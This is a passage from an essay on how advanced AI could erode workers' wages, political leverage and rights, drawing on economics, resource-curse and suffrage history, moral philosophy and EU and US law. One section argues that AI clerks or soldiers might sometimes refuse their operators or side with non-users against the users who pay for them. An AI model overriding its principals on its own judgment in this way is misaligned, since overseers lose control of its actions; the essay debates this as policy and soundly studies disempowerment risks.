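How wages change in the meantime depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move between tasks. If computing power is plentiful but no working algorithm exists yet, a skill can earn a large premium until someone automates the last task that needs it, when the wage drops at once. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, compares the current market for electricians and other building trades to this second case. Construction workers on American data centres earn about 32 percent more than those on other sites, though Restrepo expects the computers in such centres to determine their wages later.

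### Do machines need workers, or replace them?

Restrepo's result depends on every α becoming finite. If instead only people can still do some essential work, growth in everything else makes their work more valuable.

Economists call one version of this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who studied the rising cost of live performance in the 1960s. Four musicians need as long to play a Beethoven quartet as they did in 1826. Musicians' pay has risen anyway, because they could otherwise leave for industries where productivity has grown. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and if people keep attending, concerts take a growing share of their spending.

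Trammell compares machine owners to a few people who own all the oases in a desert and live well by selling water. Each can earn more by digging another oasis, but if they all keep digging until the desert becomes a swamp, the price of water falls faster than the quantity rises, and together they earn less. In the same way, if the economy still needed people for something important, more machines would lower the machine owners' combined income and raise wages. The owners would avoid this loss only if machines could do everything.

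Past evidence mostly suggests that accumulating capital does not reduce labour's share of income. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a good substitute for labour, at least in the United States. Capital also tends to receive a smaller share of income in countries with more capital per worker. But this evidence comes from machines that people had to drive, mend or supervise, so we can't use it to predict how machines that need no human workers will affect wages.

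In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a model around "weak links", tasks that limit total output however good everything else gets. They set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, at 0.3. This is well below 1, so even an infinite amount of most tasks leaves output finite. If cognitive work now earns a third of national income and machines became infinitely productive at all of it, output would rise by less than a fifth.

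Computers follow the same pattern. The share of American business income that goes to owners of computers peaked at about 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computing power has grown enormously. The price of computing fell faster than its quantity rose.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate three futures that differ only in what happens to the last few tasks:

| What happens to the last tasks | Capital's share of income in the long run |
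|---|---|
| Machines never take over 3 percent of them | Falls to zero |
| Machines take over ever more but never finish | Settles near 36 percent |
| Machines take over all of them by some date | Rises to 100 percent |

So a small share of the work determines whether workers end up with nearly all of national income or none of it. This is the strongest economic case for a capacity-based plan, but it also shows how much such a plan has to get right. If automation continues at its historical pace, the three paths of income per person are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so nobody could use growth figures to tell which future was coming. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth in the simulation explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

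Jones and Tonetti chose the 3 percent figure to illustrate a possibility. They give examples of work that seems likely to stay human for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Machines could still take over this work later, so the examples do not support the first row of the table. Jones and Tonetti also used ChatGPT to estimate how much work machines had taken over in the past, a step they call "heroic".

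Trammell adds that workers can lose their share of income even if nobody automates their exact job, as long as machines make something that customers accept in its place. For example, people with a good recording may go to fewer live concerts, even though a recording is not the same thing. So the last 3 percent would have to be work for which people will not accept a substitute.

### How long could physical work protect the labour share?

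Manual skill has resisted automation longest, so it may well be the last weak link. Bara adds it to Restrepo's model. In his example, half the value of output comes from cognitive work and half from physical work, and replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as replacing an hour of cognitive work. Machines take over the cognitive work after about 12 years, and labour's share of income falls to one half. It stays there until machines take over the physical work, after about 92 years, and then drops to zero.

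If labour kept its half share for eighty years, that would be long enough for most people alive today. But Bara assumes that computing power grows by about 22 percent a year. If it doubled every year instead, machines would take over the physical work after about 27 years. This could also happen sooner if engineers found ways for robots to do the same work with fewer calculations. Labour would keep its half permanently only if some essential physical task had an infinite α, or if computing power stopped growing first.

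Thompson and colleagues think growth in computing power could slow. Annual improvement in chips' performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013, and chip components are approaching the size of atoms. They also cite an analysis which found that, for tasks computer vision can already do, people would remain cheaper than automation for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. But they also estimate that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. A slowdown in chips alone might therefore give workers less time than it seems to.

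### When would the human premium be enough?

Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can make up for any lack of human touch. Thompson and colleagues respond with the example of sport. Spectators care about human struggle and achievement, so it's hard to say how much computing power would be equivalent to an athlete. Sport is a better example than therapy, because therapy patients may mainly want to get well.

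However, the example weakens Restrepo's premise more than his conclusion. Thompson and colleagues show that an economy can grow without limit even if machines do only some kinds of work, provided those are enough to keep output growing. The athletes then keep their jobs for ever, but if there is a limit to what spectators will pay for sport, athletes' share of the growing economy still shrinks towards zero.

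To keep the labour share high, then, the human premium has to grow with the economy. The Forethought essay has a simple example of how it could. Suppose each person's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of goods made by machines and L the quantity of human services, such as live music. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction, and human services can never provide more than one. With L fixed at 1, and prices that reflect what one more unit of each is worth to buyers, the labour share works out as follows:

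| Machine-made goods per person | Labour share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Nobody in this economy cares much about human services. But once people own ten of everything, an eleventh is worth almost nothing to them, while a concert is worth as much as ever, so they end up spending nearly all their money on one another's services.

In general, the labour share avoids shrinking only if each doubling in the quantity of machine-made goods, such as cars and clothes, cuts their price relative to human services by at least half. If the price falls by exactly half, the share stays the same. If it falls by less, the share shrinks for as long as that continues. The condition must also hold for everything else people buy, including land.

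Forethought argues that the condition will probably fail:

- **Other things stay scarce too.** Natural beaches, historical artefacts and patented inventions don't become plentiful just because machines do, so their owners could collect the income that musicians were hoping for.
- **People use some goods to beat one another.** If the other side in a lawsuit doubles its spending on AI lawyers, you have a reason to double yours, however much both of you already spend.
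- **People may never tire of some goods.** A rich person with enough cars may still pay for extra years of life, or give to charity on a scale that no amount of capital exhausts.
- **Human services take time.** An evening at a play is an evening away from something else. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people might not go to the play even if it were free.

One kind of good that does not meet the condition is enough to push the labour share towards zero if spending on it comes to dominate the economy. Performers also start from a low base, since all wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation add up to less than 0.6 percent of national income.

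The economist Imas makes the best case on the other side in *What will be scarce?* He expects spending to move to a "relational sector", where the person who provides a service is part of its value, much as it moved from food to manufactured goods and then to services. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now. According to research he cites, over three quarters of such shifts happen because people get richer and want different things, and the rest because relative prices change.

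Imas and his co-author also tested part of this with art prints. Exclusivity raised bids by 44 percent for human-made prints but by only 21 percent for AI-made ones, perhaps because buyers feel that a machine can always make another copy. Imas's favourite commercial example is Starbucks, which automated more of its work, then reversed course and hired more baristas per shop.

EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* makes a similar case with waiters. Restaurants have had ordering tablets for over a decade, yet the United States still employs 1.9 million waiters, and official forecasters expect that number to fall by only 1 percent over the next decade. But tablets can't bring food to the table, so these jobs may remain as much because robots have progressed slowly as because customers like talking to waiters.

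Imas accepts that the labour share may fall and argues only that it will stay substantial, which is a weaker claim than his title might suggest. Part of his evidence is that rich households already spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive services. Trammell, in an exchange with Imas, objects that this may not predict what everyone will buy when everyone is rich. You couldn't learn how an American on $40,000 a year spends his money by studying someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income, who paid servants to do the washing that the American does with a machine.

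The objection seems logically right to me, but it shows only that we can't tell from today's spending patterns whether the condition will hold. Those patterns do suggest that many people could keep earning money from human services for a long time while labour's share of income falls.

### From a wage to a say

Workers could lose influence even if Restrepo's reassurance about average wages is right. In the earlier example, workers' earnings rose from 60 to 100 while the rest of the economy's income rose from 40 to 9,900. The workers can buy more food than before, but they have much less chance of outbidding the owners of machines for a newspaper, a lobbying firm or a house in the capital. How much political influence a worker can buy with her wage depends largely on how much money other people have.

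The wage may not be safe either. Restrepo assumes that workers receive the full value of what they add to output, as they would in a competitive market. But someone has to keep the market competitive. Thompson and colleagues warn that the shareholders of AGI firms could gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then receive less.

A worker with little money may still have leverage if others need her to keep working. Her leverage depends more on whether her work is bottleneck or supplementary than on how well it pays. If every power engineer in a country walked out today, the government would be negotiating by the end of the day. If every potter, novelist and wedding singer in an AGI economy did the same, people would miss them, but the electricity supply and tax revenue would continue. Restrepo says that "we would not be missed" in the AGI world, whereas the economy would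 collapse if half of us stopped working today.

The number of people who have a skill matters too. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) warn that AI could make the expertise of a few more valuable and dilute everyone else's, though they also think it could open well-paid professions to more people. Imas, describing their work, explains that earlier automation did both. Accounting software took over the simpler parts of bookkeeping, so the remaining work became more specialised and better paid, but fewer people qualified for it. Inventory systems took over the harder parts of warehouse work, so more people could do it, and wages fell.

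Most people gain no leverage from the skills that stay human, whether those skills are rare or common. If only a few thousand experts can check the work of advanced AI, they may have great influence. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that the cost of human checking is the real bottleneck to growth, and if so, those experts might even be able to halt the economy. But a bus driver would gain no such influence from being human. If nearly everyone can do the remaining work, an employer can replace anyone who refuses.

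A common skill can still be well paid if there is enough essential work to keep everyone busy. This happens in Jones and Tonetti's simulation with 3 percent of tasks left to people, where labour as a whole is scarce even though no worker's skill is rare. Workers could then halt the economy only by acting together. A strike by a tenth of them would fail if the rest took over the most urgent jobs.

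Even workers with a rare and essential skill can lose a strike. In 1981 some 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and those who had stayed at work kept most flights running. The government needed only enough replacements to get through the strike, and they didn't have to be as good as the strikers. A machine could provide that temporary cover long before it was good enough to do the job permanently.

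Trammell suggests that people might keep power even if production doesn't need them, because they could still do damage. He doesn't want anyone to be able to cripple the world, but he thinks the ability to disrupt could be spread widely enough to give ordinary people a say. Weak links would make disruption easier. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damaging one link can do great harm.

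The ability to threaten disaster would be a poor basis for human standing. To bargain with a threat, people have to be able to promise that the damage will stop once they get what they want, and individuals who can each cause a disaster can't promise that for one another. A reader who replied to Trammell added that the most frightening weapons, such as engineered viruses, endanger people more than they endanger a state that runs on machines, and that a state that feared its population might use them would have a motive to keep it small and closely guarded.

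## Do institutions serve people they no longer need?

Entitlement-based plans rely on the legal rights people still have when they can no longer withhold their work and can't safely threaten anyone. But governments introduced pensions and widened the vote while they needed most people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. If that need is what made governments keep their promises, rights will weaken along with wages, and both kinds of plan will fail.

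### Votes, purchases and the need for human work

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep large institutions working for them. Explicit control consists of deliberate acts such as voting, choosing what to buy, striking and boycotting. Implicit control comes from the institutions' reliance on human work and thought. A government that lets its schools collapse will run short of engineers, whatever voters think of the schools. They say implicit control is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

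Their argument is that losing implicit control also weakens explicit control, and they apply it to the economy, culture and the state.

Household spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, so firms mostly produce what households want. But households get most of their money from work. If wages shrink relative to the rest of the economy, households can still choose freely what to buy, but their choices direct a smaller share of production. Strikes lose their force once AI can do the strikers' jobs, and a boycott matters less to a firm that sells mainly to other firms.

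Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them. A custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how much harm a successful custom could do. That limit may no longer hold, because AI systems can write, recommend and repeat a message that no human believes. This is the most speculative part of the argument, since AI systems still write mostly for human readers, who can ignore what they read.

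The state needs people to pay taxes, run offices and carry weapons, and any of them may refuse. In February 1917 soldiers in Petrograd fired on demonstrators one day and mutinied the next, and the tsar abdicated within days. A government with an automated police force and army would not face that risk. It could still hold elections, but fewer people could stop it from ignoring the results.

Voters could try to repair the economic damage by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this shifts the burden to the state. Citizens who used to fund the government would now depend on it, so leverage would shift from them to the government. The companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying against the tax. All this could happen without a plot by machines or billionaires, because each manager or minister has an ordinary reason to replace people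 with something cheaper and better.

The argument gives good reason to think that governments would lose less by neglecting people than they do now. It is less clear why a government would want to neglect them, especially in an economy rich enough to support everyone at little cost.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten these institutions' hold on power. AGI would remove the first reason and might remove the second. States also compete, so a country that spent its AI revenue on a basic income could fall behind one that spent it on more computing power.

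Drago and Laine name this after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens badly. A government funded by oil, known as a rentier state, gains little from educated and productive citizens it could tax. They use the comparison to answer people who expect some jobs to stay human because customers insist on it. Parents may always want a human teacher, but a state that gains nothing from educated children has less reason to pay for the school.

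Resource wealth can lead to very different results. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both took in slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in each country one autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think rulers share resource wealth when they fear for their survival, and Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion.

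Omanis did well partly because they were dangerous to their rulers, even though the oil industry needed few of them. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would work against a state with advanced AI. A ruler who buys off the public can always return to repression, better surveillance would expose most plots, and cheap drones could defeat an uprising.

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and the country was a stable democracy with capable officials long before it found oil. Drago and Laine accept the example but point out that few countries are so well governed. Norway shows that a good democracy can manage a windfall, but it is a flawed model for an AGI economy because the state still needs its people. Oil provides about 30 percent of the state's revenue, and much of the rest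 comes from Norwegians who work, pay tax and could go on strike.

### What oil did to governments

In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) reviews hundreds of studies on the political effects of resource wealth and concludes that oil and gas make authoritarian governments last longer. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with a higher oil and gas income per person than Mexico made a successful transition to democracy. The evidence on existing democracies is mixed, and some studies find that oil made them more stable.

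Haber and Menaldo (2008) argued in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* that there was no political resource curse. Comparing rich and poor producers can mislead because they differ in many other ways, so Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time. They found that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with weaker democracy. The version published in 2011 used data going back to 1800.

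Andersen and Ross reanalysed those data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that both sides were partly right. There was no strong sign of a curse before the 1970s, but after 1980 the countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments taking a larger share of the oil profits. A handful of foreign companies had kept most of those profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms.

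If they are right, the danger comes from government revenue that doesn't come from citizens. AI profits go mostly to private companies, so governments will have to tax those companies as they do other firms. A government that owned its country's AI would be more like an oil state. Private ownership would also be risky, because a few companies might become rich enough to dominate the government.

The dispute about oil continues. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner argue that the curse is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula and disappears when they correct for the unusual way some of those tiny states survived. Oil producers in Latin America became democratic, and oil may even have helped some new democracies last.

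This evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Drago and Laine need. Money that doesn't depend on citizens probably helps dictators stay in power, but no one has shown that it turns established democracies into dictatorships. On the other hand, every oil state has needed people to staff its ministries and police its streets, so we can't learn from oil states what happens when a government needs almost nobody.

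The Gulf states also show that being needed does not bring rights. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents and do most of the work. They cannot vote in national elections, and employers can usually recruit replacements from abroad. Citizens receive public jobs and generous benefits because of their legal membership, even though the economy needs their labour much less.

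### Why elites shared the vote

The history of voting rights is a more direct test, because it concerns influence as well as money. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer men the vote mainly to prevent revolution. The poor could organise a serious revolt only occasionally. When they did, the rich could promise them money, but had no reason to keep paying once the danger passed. Giving them the vote made the promise believable, because the poor could then set taxes themselves.

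Some made-up numbers show how their model works. Suppose a poor family gets 40 a year without redistribution, 70 with it, and 60 after a revolution, which destroys part of the economy. The rich pay only in years when a revolt is possible, and the family gives each year's income nine tenths of the weight of the year before. In a dangerous year, the promise of money is then worth the same to the family as a steady yearly income of

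70 − 27 × (1 − q)

where q is the chance that any later year will be dangerous too. If q is 0.8, the promise is worth about 65, which is better than revolution, so the rich can pay up and keep power. If q is 0.2, it is worth about 48, and only the vote will prevent a revolt.

Oddly, then, people who pose a constant threat get welfare rather than the vote, which goes to those who pose a threat only occasionally. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state before it became a full democracy.

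If surveillance and drones reduced q to zero, the rich in this model would give the poor neither money nor votes. But people in democracies already have the vote, and Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take it away, arguing that people are hard to exclude once they have formed parties. That is reasonable for the nineteenth century, but how hard it is depends on how well the parties can resist, which AI might change.

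Black men in the American South gained the vote after the Civil War, but from about 1890 the southern states took it away through poll taxes, literacy tests and violence. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. White landowners depended on Black labour throughout, so this is evidence that people can lose rights even while they are needed.

Other historians and economists doubt that the threat of revolution was so important. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, show how an elite might widen the vote without any threat. When few people can vote, politicians win by doing favours for the small group of voters who might switch sides, and the rest of the elite gets nothing. A larger electorate makes favours too expensive, so politicians compete by offering things that benefit everyone.

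British cities badly needed sewers, clean water and paved roads. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832, and it spread from poor districts to rich ones. As more people gained the vote, local governments' share of public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase went on these works.

This account depends on the rich sharing streets and diseases with the poor, not on the poor being dangerous or even useful. Machine owners who lived far from everyone else, with their own clinics, would have less reason to care. They might still want a large electorate to keep politicians honest, even after automation.

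*Conquered or Granted?* (2009) analyses voting reforms around the world and finds evidence for both explanations. Governments mostly extended the vote to poorer classes in response to threats of revolution, while parties seem to have extended it to women when they expected to gain electorally.

Party competition is the best reason to think that people could keep the vote after they stop being economically useful. A party that depends on pensioners' votes will defend their right to vote, even if they can no longer do anything an employer wants. But this protection lasts only while the losing side accepts defeat. If a government could ignore an election without consequences, its opponents' need for votes would not protect anyone.

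### After the mass army

Military technology has already removed one reason for governments to need their people. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, a very large army would have starved, because it had to live off the surrounding land. Railways allowed states to feed millions of soldiers, and some could put a tenth of their population in uniform. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when a state first made major use of railways in war, and shrank after about 1970, as missiles and precision weapons made huge armies less useful. Onorato and colleagues are less sure of the later change than of the earlier one.

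The mass wars of the twentieth century coincided with higher taxes on the rich, and many scholars think the wars helped create the welfare state. If so, the end of mass armies should have put both at risk.

Some institutions did shrink. For example, the top rate of American income tax fell from 70 percent in 1980 to 37 percent today. But no established rich democracy took the vote away from the poor when it stopped needing them as infantry, and average public social spending in developed countries rose from roughly 15 percent of GDP in 1980 to more than 20 percent. Institutions can evidently outlive one of the reasons for creating them by half a century. This is only a partial test, however, because governments still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers.

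### Pensioners, and people with nothing to withhold

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) think the pessimists may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, including destitute people, disabled people and especially the elderly. They write that no law of nature prevents this from continuing indefinitely.

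They explain how it could last without any threat from the people who receive the money. If one rich citizen cheats on her taxes, the others pay for the courts that force her to pay. They keep paying their own taxes because the same would happen to them if they cheated. As long as everyone expects this to continue, nobody gains by dropping out.

An arrangement like this can be stable, but so can a less generous one in which the owners of machines enforce contracts and property rights among themselves and pay nothing to anyone else. Trammell and Ho concede that a shock, or a new bargain among the wealthy, could upset the generous version. They compare it with a world in which robot-owners deal only with people who give to the public every year. That could also work in theory, but they know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

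Pensioners are a poor test of whether transfers can last without leverage, because they have a lot of it. About three quarters of American citizens aged 65 to 74 voted in the 2020 presidential election, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24. Workers also expect to grow old, so when they support pensions they are partly protecting themselves. The same is true of disability benefits, since anybody may become disabled. But someone who owned a thousand robots would have little reason to expect to live one day on the basic income she was paying for.

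A closer test is how people have treated groups that could not hurt them and that they did not expect to join. Nineteenth-century English paupers roughly fit this description. The 1832 reform gave the vote to many middle-class men, who paid for poor relief, but not to the people who received it. Two years later Parliament made relief much harsher. Lizzeri and Persico report that spending on it fell from 2 percent of GDP in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century. Spending never fell to zero, but transfers to the poor increased only after the 1890s, when many working men had the vote.

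Poor people abroad have even less power over the governments that help them. In 2024 the main donor countries gave about a third of one percent of national income in foreign aid, some of it for strategic reasons. They spent more than fifty times as much on social programmes at home. The United States closed its aid agency in 2025.

American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenics laws, many of them for supposed mental deficiency. Nazi Germany murdered about 70,000 psychiatric and disabled patients in 1940 and 1941, after years of propaganda that presented such people as a cost to healthy workers. Yet rich countries now pay for lifelong care for many people with severe intellectual disabilities who will never hold a job. Disabled people did not become more productive or more dangerous, so this change is good evidence that moral progress can protect people who have no leverage.

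Much of that progress came from parents, who campaigned, voted and went to court on their children's behalf. Powerless groups have always lived among people with some power, a few of whom loved them or felt ashamed of how others treated them. If advanced AI caused nearly everyone to lose leverage at once, the only people left with the power to help them would be the owners of the machines and whoever commanded the police.

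Even slight generosity from those owners might keep people comfortable. If an economy grew from 100 to 10,000, as in the earlier example, transferring the same small share of output as today's foreign aid would provide about 33, or a third of what the economy used to produce. Land and energy might cost much more, so the money could buy less than this suggests. Even if the transfers kept people comfortable, recipients would have little influence over the donors, just as a farmer in Malawi has little influence over the German budget. Resources are therefore the part of human standing most likely to survive on goodwill alone, and influence is the least likely.

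### Could AI itself keep governments responsive?

The argument so far rests on the assumption that AI clerks and soldiers would do whatever their owners told them, but developers could build systems that refuse some orders. An AI officer that would not fire on a crowd, or an AI clerk that would not falsify a vote count, could replace the protection that disobedient humans used to provide. Such systems might be more reliable than humans, since human soldiers often do fire when ordered to.

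OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, shows how a developer might begin. Under it, the models should follow the intent behind people's instructions but refuse orders that cross firm boundaries OpenAI sets.

For this to protect citizens, the models would have to serve the right people. Suppose a benefits office tells its AI to look for reasons to reject claims. The officials and the claimants each have an intent, and a model that is faithful to the officials may leave the claimants with less control over their lives, even if it is honest and polite to everyone. To replace human checks on government, the model would sometimes have to side with people who are not its users against the users who pay for it.

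A developer could write rules that require an AI to refuse flagrant orders, such as an order to rig an election. But gradual disempowerment consists mostly of smaller decisions that each look reasonable. Kulveit and colleagues warn that society could drift away from human interests even if every AI system correctly followed its instructions.

Developers can also change the rules their models follow. OpenAI, for example, has revised its Model Spec several times. A government that disliked a model's ethical constraints could demand a version without them, buy from a less scrupulous company, or train its own model. Citizens would then need enough influence over companies and governments to keep the constraints in place, which is the influence the AI was supposed to protect.

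Well-designed AI could still make that influence easier to keep. A would-be autocrat who needs thousands of human officers has to win them over gradually, and some will reveal his plans. If the officers are copies of one model, built to obey the courts, he has to change the model, and a law could require outside inspectors to check for such changes. But if he succeeds, he gains control of every officer at once.

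## Can rights and law protect people whatever they can do?

Many people who could neither earn a wage nor frighten a government now receive lifelong care because others came to believe they were owed it. If most people lose their economic and political leverage, their protection will depend heavily on the grounds for that belief. An argument that people deserve protection because they can reason has never covered people who cannot, and it will soon apply to some machines.

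### What a person's status rests on

Immanuel Kant based human standing on reason. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that beings without reason are "things", which have value only as means, while rational beings are "persons", whom nobody may treat merely as a means. For Kant, reason includes the ability to act on a principle that you could want everyone to follow, so solving puzzles doesn't make a crow a person.

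The American philosopher Jeff McMahan uses a wider set of mental capacities, including self-awareness. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he sets a threshold above which we owe everyone equal respect, so killing a dull man is as wrong as killing a brilliant one. Below it, the wrongness of killing depends on the strength of the victim's interest in living on, which is weaker in a being that hardly anticipates its future.

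Both views explain why an adult matters more than an oyster without simply favouring our own species. But any threshold high enough to exclude a pig also excludes newborn babies, some people with severe intellectual disabilities and people in the last stages of dementia. McMahan accepts much of this. He thinks that a human whose mental capacities have never exceeded a dog's has no higher status than the dog in his own right, though his relatives have special reasons to look after him. He would close part of the gap between how we treat such humans and how we treat animals by treating animals far better.

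The other problem concerns machines. Kant meant his principle to apply to all rational beings, so a Kantian can't exclude one because it is made of silicon. If status kept rising with ability, better reasoners would outrank us. McMahan's threshold prevents that, but it is suspiciously convenient to set it just below the ordinary human adult. A much cleverer being might see good reasons to set another just below itself.

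One reply is that machines only imitate reason, because they lack free will or consciousness. Even if that is true, it doesn't give status to humans who fall below the threshold. Another reply is that status comes from belonging to a kind whose adults normally reason, so babies would have it too. But McMahan imagines a chimpanzee that grows up with human intelligence after gene therapy. It would seem to deserve a person's status even though chimpanzees normally lack the capacities, so the kind can't be all that matters.

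Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, tries to make human standing depend less on ability. In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012), he describes dignity as a legal rank that once belonged to nobles and now belongs to everyone. A duke did not have to be clever to hold his rank. In *One Another's Equals* (2017), he asks what could justify giving everyone that rank. His answer returns to abilities such as reason and love, but he says that it matters only whether someone falls within the human range, just as a village barely inside the French border is as much in France as Paris is. He includes people who never develop these abilities because their lives are still human lives, and lacking the abilities is a misfortune for a human but not for a dog.

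Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe intellectual disabilities, relies even less on ability. In *Love's Labor* (1999) she bases equality on the fact that each of us is some mother's child, and in a later reply to McMahan she compares being human to belonging to a family, where nobody has to earn a place. McMahan objects that family ties give reasons only to family members. His objection matters more here than in their original dispute, because a powerful AI would be outside the human family.

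*Antiqua et nova*, a document on AI that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, warns against valuing people for the work they can do. It grounds human worth in being created in the image of God, which is as true of an unconscious patient as of anyone else. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives no such ground, because its drafters could not agree on one. It says that all human beings are born equal in dignity and rights, and although it adds that they have reason and conscience, it sets no test of either. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in the discussions around it, reported that the participants agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

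Each of these accounts relies on something an opponent can reject, whether faith, kinship or a legal convention. The safest position is probably that being human is enough for full status but may not be the only way to have it. This protects a woman with dementia and leaves open whether machines could have full status too. Extending some rights to machines would take nothing from people, since sparing a machine from cruelty does not expose anyone else to it. But if an AI could vote and make a million copies of itself that could also vote, the copies could outvote people, even though people would still have the right to vote.

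### Rights people hold and roles the law reserves

Some legal rights, such as the right not to be assaulted, belong to everyone, including people who can no longer speak or feed themselves. A role reserved for humans belongs only to the person who holds it, and it protects others only if that person uses it on their behalf. Joseph Weizenbaum's demand that computers stay out of certain human roles would need rules that reserve those roles for people.

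The best-known European rule combines the two. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them, as the refusal of a loan does. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Companies that rely on an exception must provide safeguards. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, these may include a right to human intervention.

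In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to escape Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had formally refused a loan, but the court held that the agency's automated score was itself the decision if the bank drew strongly on it.

Article 22 still applies as adopted, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A May draft by the Council of the EU (2026), which represents national governments, kept the right but would apparently let a company use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. The Council settled its position on the whole package in October. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus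 negotiating stance*, negotiations must wait for the European Parliament. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to be ready in February.

The EU's AI Act covers systems whether or not their decisions are fully automated. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses benefit claims, to design them so that a human overseer can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. The overseer doesn't have to make the decisions herself. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. That law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The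 new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service.

In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may use AI for billing and, if the client consents, for keeping records, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions. It is less clear whether the law covers someone who talks to a general chatbot about her marriage. Kuta and colleagues found no clear difference in effectiveness between a general chatbot and a purpose-built therapy app, so the law may protect therapists' professional title better than it protects them from losing clients to general chatbots.

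American copyright law reserves authorship for human beings. In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that, by his account, a program had made on its own. Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain* reports that he listed the program as sole author and himself only as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and in 2025 a federal appeals court agreed that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* on 2 March 2026. The Court could still take up the question in another case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

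People may still make pictures with a machine under this rule, but the pictures get no copyright, so anyone may copy them. A film studio therefore has a reason to employ a human artist, because it makes its money from things that others may not copy, but a café that wants a poster for its window has no such reason. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* points out that the courts have not settled how much human involvement is enough for copyright, so even the studio may not need much from the artist. In January 2025 the Copyright Office registered a picture that a man had put together from AI-made pieces, because of how he had selected and arranged them.

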